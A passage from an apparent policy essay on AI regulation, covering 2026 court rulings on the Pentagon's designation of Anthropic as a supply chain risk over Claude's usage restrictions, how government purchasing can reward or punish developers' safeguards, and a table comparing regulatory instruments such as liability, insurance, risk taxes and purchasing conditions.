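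A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion on 25 September, in a separate case about another supply chain law. The 2–1 ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect.

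On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government.

The department had a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that military operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military uses AI. But these are much stronger arguments for buying from another supplier than for threatening Anthropic's sales to other customers. The department could buy elsewhere,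 as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

A large buyer can therefore make a safeguard profitable by requiring independent testing, or very expensive to keep by threatening the developer with the loss of billions of dollars. Other developers now know that restricting how their AI is used can bring them into conflict with the government, and some may decide not to do it. Congress could make them less afraid of setting such restrictions by writing the main purchasing conditions into law and ensuring that a developer that refuses them loses only the contract.

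### How the instruments compare

The table below includes the instruments from earlier sections. The third column shows who pays first, since developers may recover their costs through higher prices.

| Instrument | What the regulator or court must know | Who pays first | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm and how large it was; for negligence, also what care was reasonable | Developer, after the harm | Traceable harms that the developer can afford |
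| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | Developer, through premiums | Large accidents within insurers' means |
| Disclosure rules | Whether companies' reports are true | Developer | Failures that customers would punish |
| Minimum standards | How much protection is worth its cost | Developer; users whose requests it blocks | Catastrophes, and harms to strangers |
| Waiting periods | Which models count as new, and how developers use them | Developer; users who wait | Dangers from rapid self-improvement |
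| Independent checks | Whether the checkers are competent and honest | Developer or a public fund | Failures that outsiders can't see |
| Capped trial, then approval | Expected harm before and after the trial | Developer; users who wait | Reversible harms that appear in early use |
| Risk tax | The chance and size of harm from each model | Developer, before the harm | Frequent, measurable harms |
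| Deposit | How much to hold, and whether the model caused harm | Developer, before release | Traceable harms that appear within a few years |
| Subsidy for adoption | What companies would do without it | Taxpayers | Harms with a known but expensive safeguard |
| Public research | Which projects are promising | Taxpayers | Harms with no cheap safeguard yet |
| Purchasing conditions | Which safeguards to require, and whether the supplier has them | Developer; taxpayers, if prices rise | Failures in public services; wider harms if the safeguards cover all customers |
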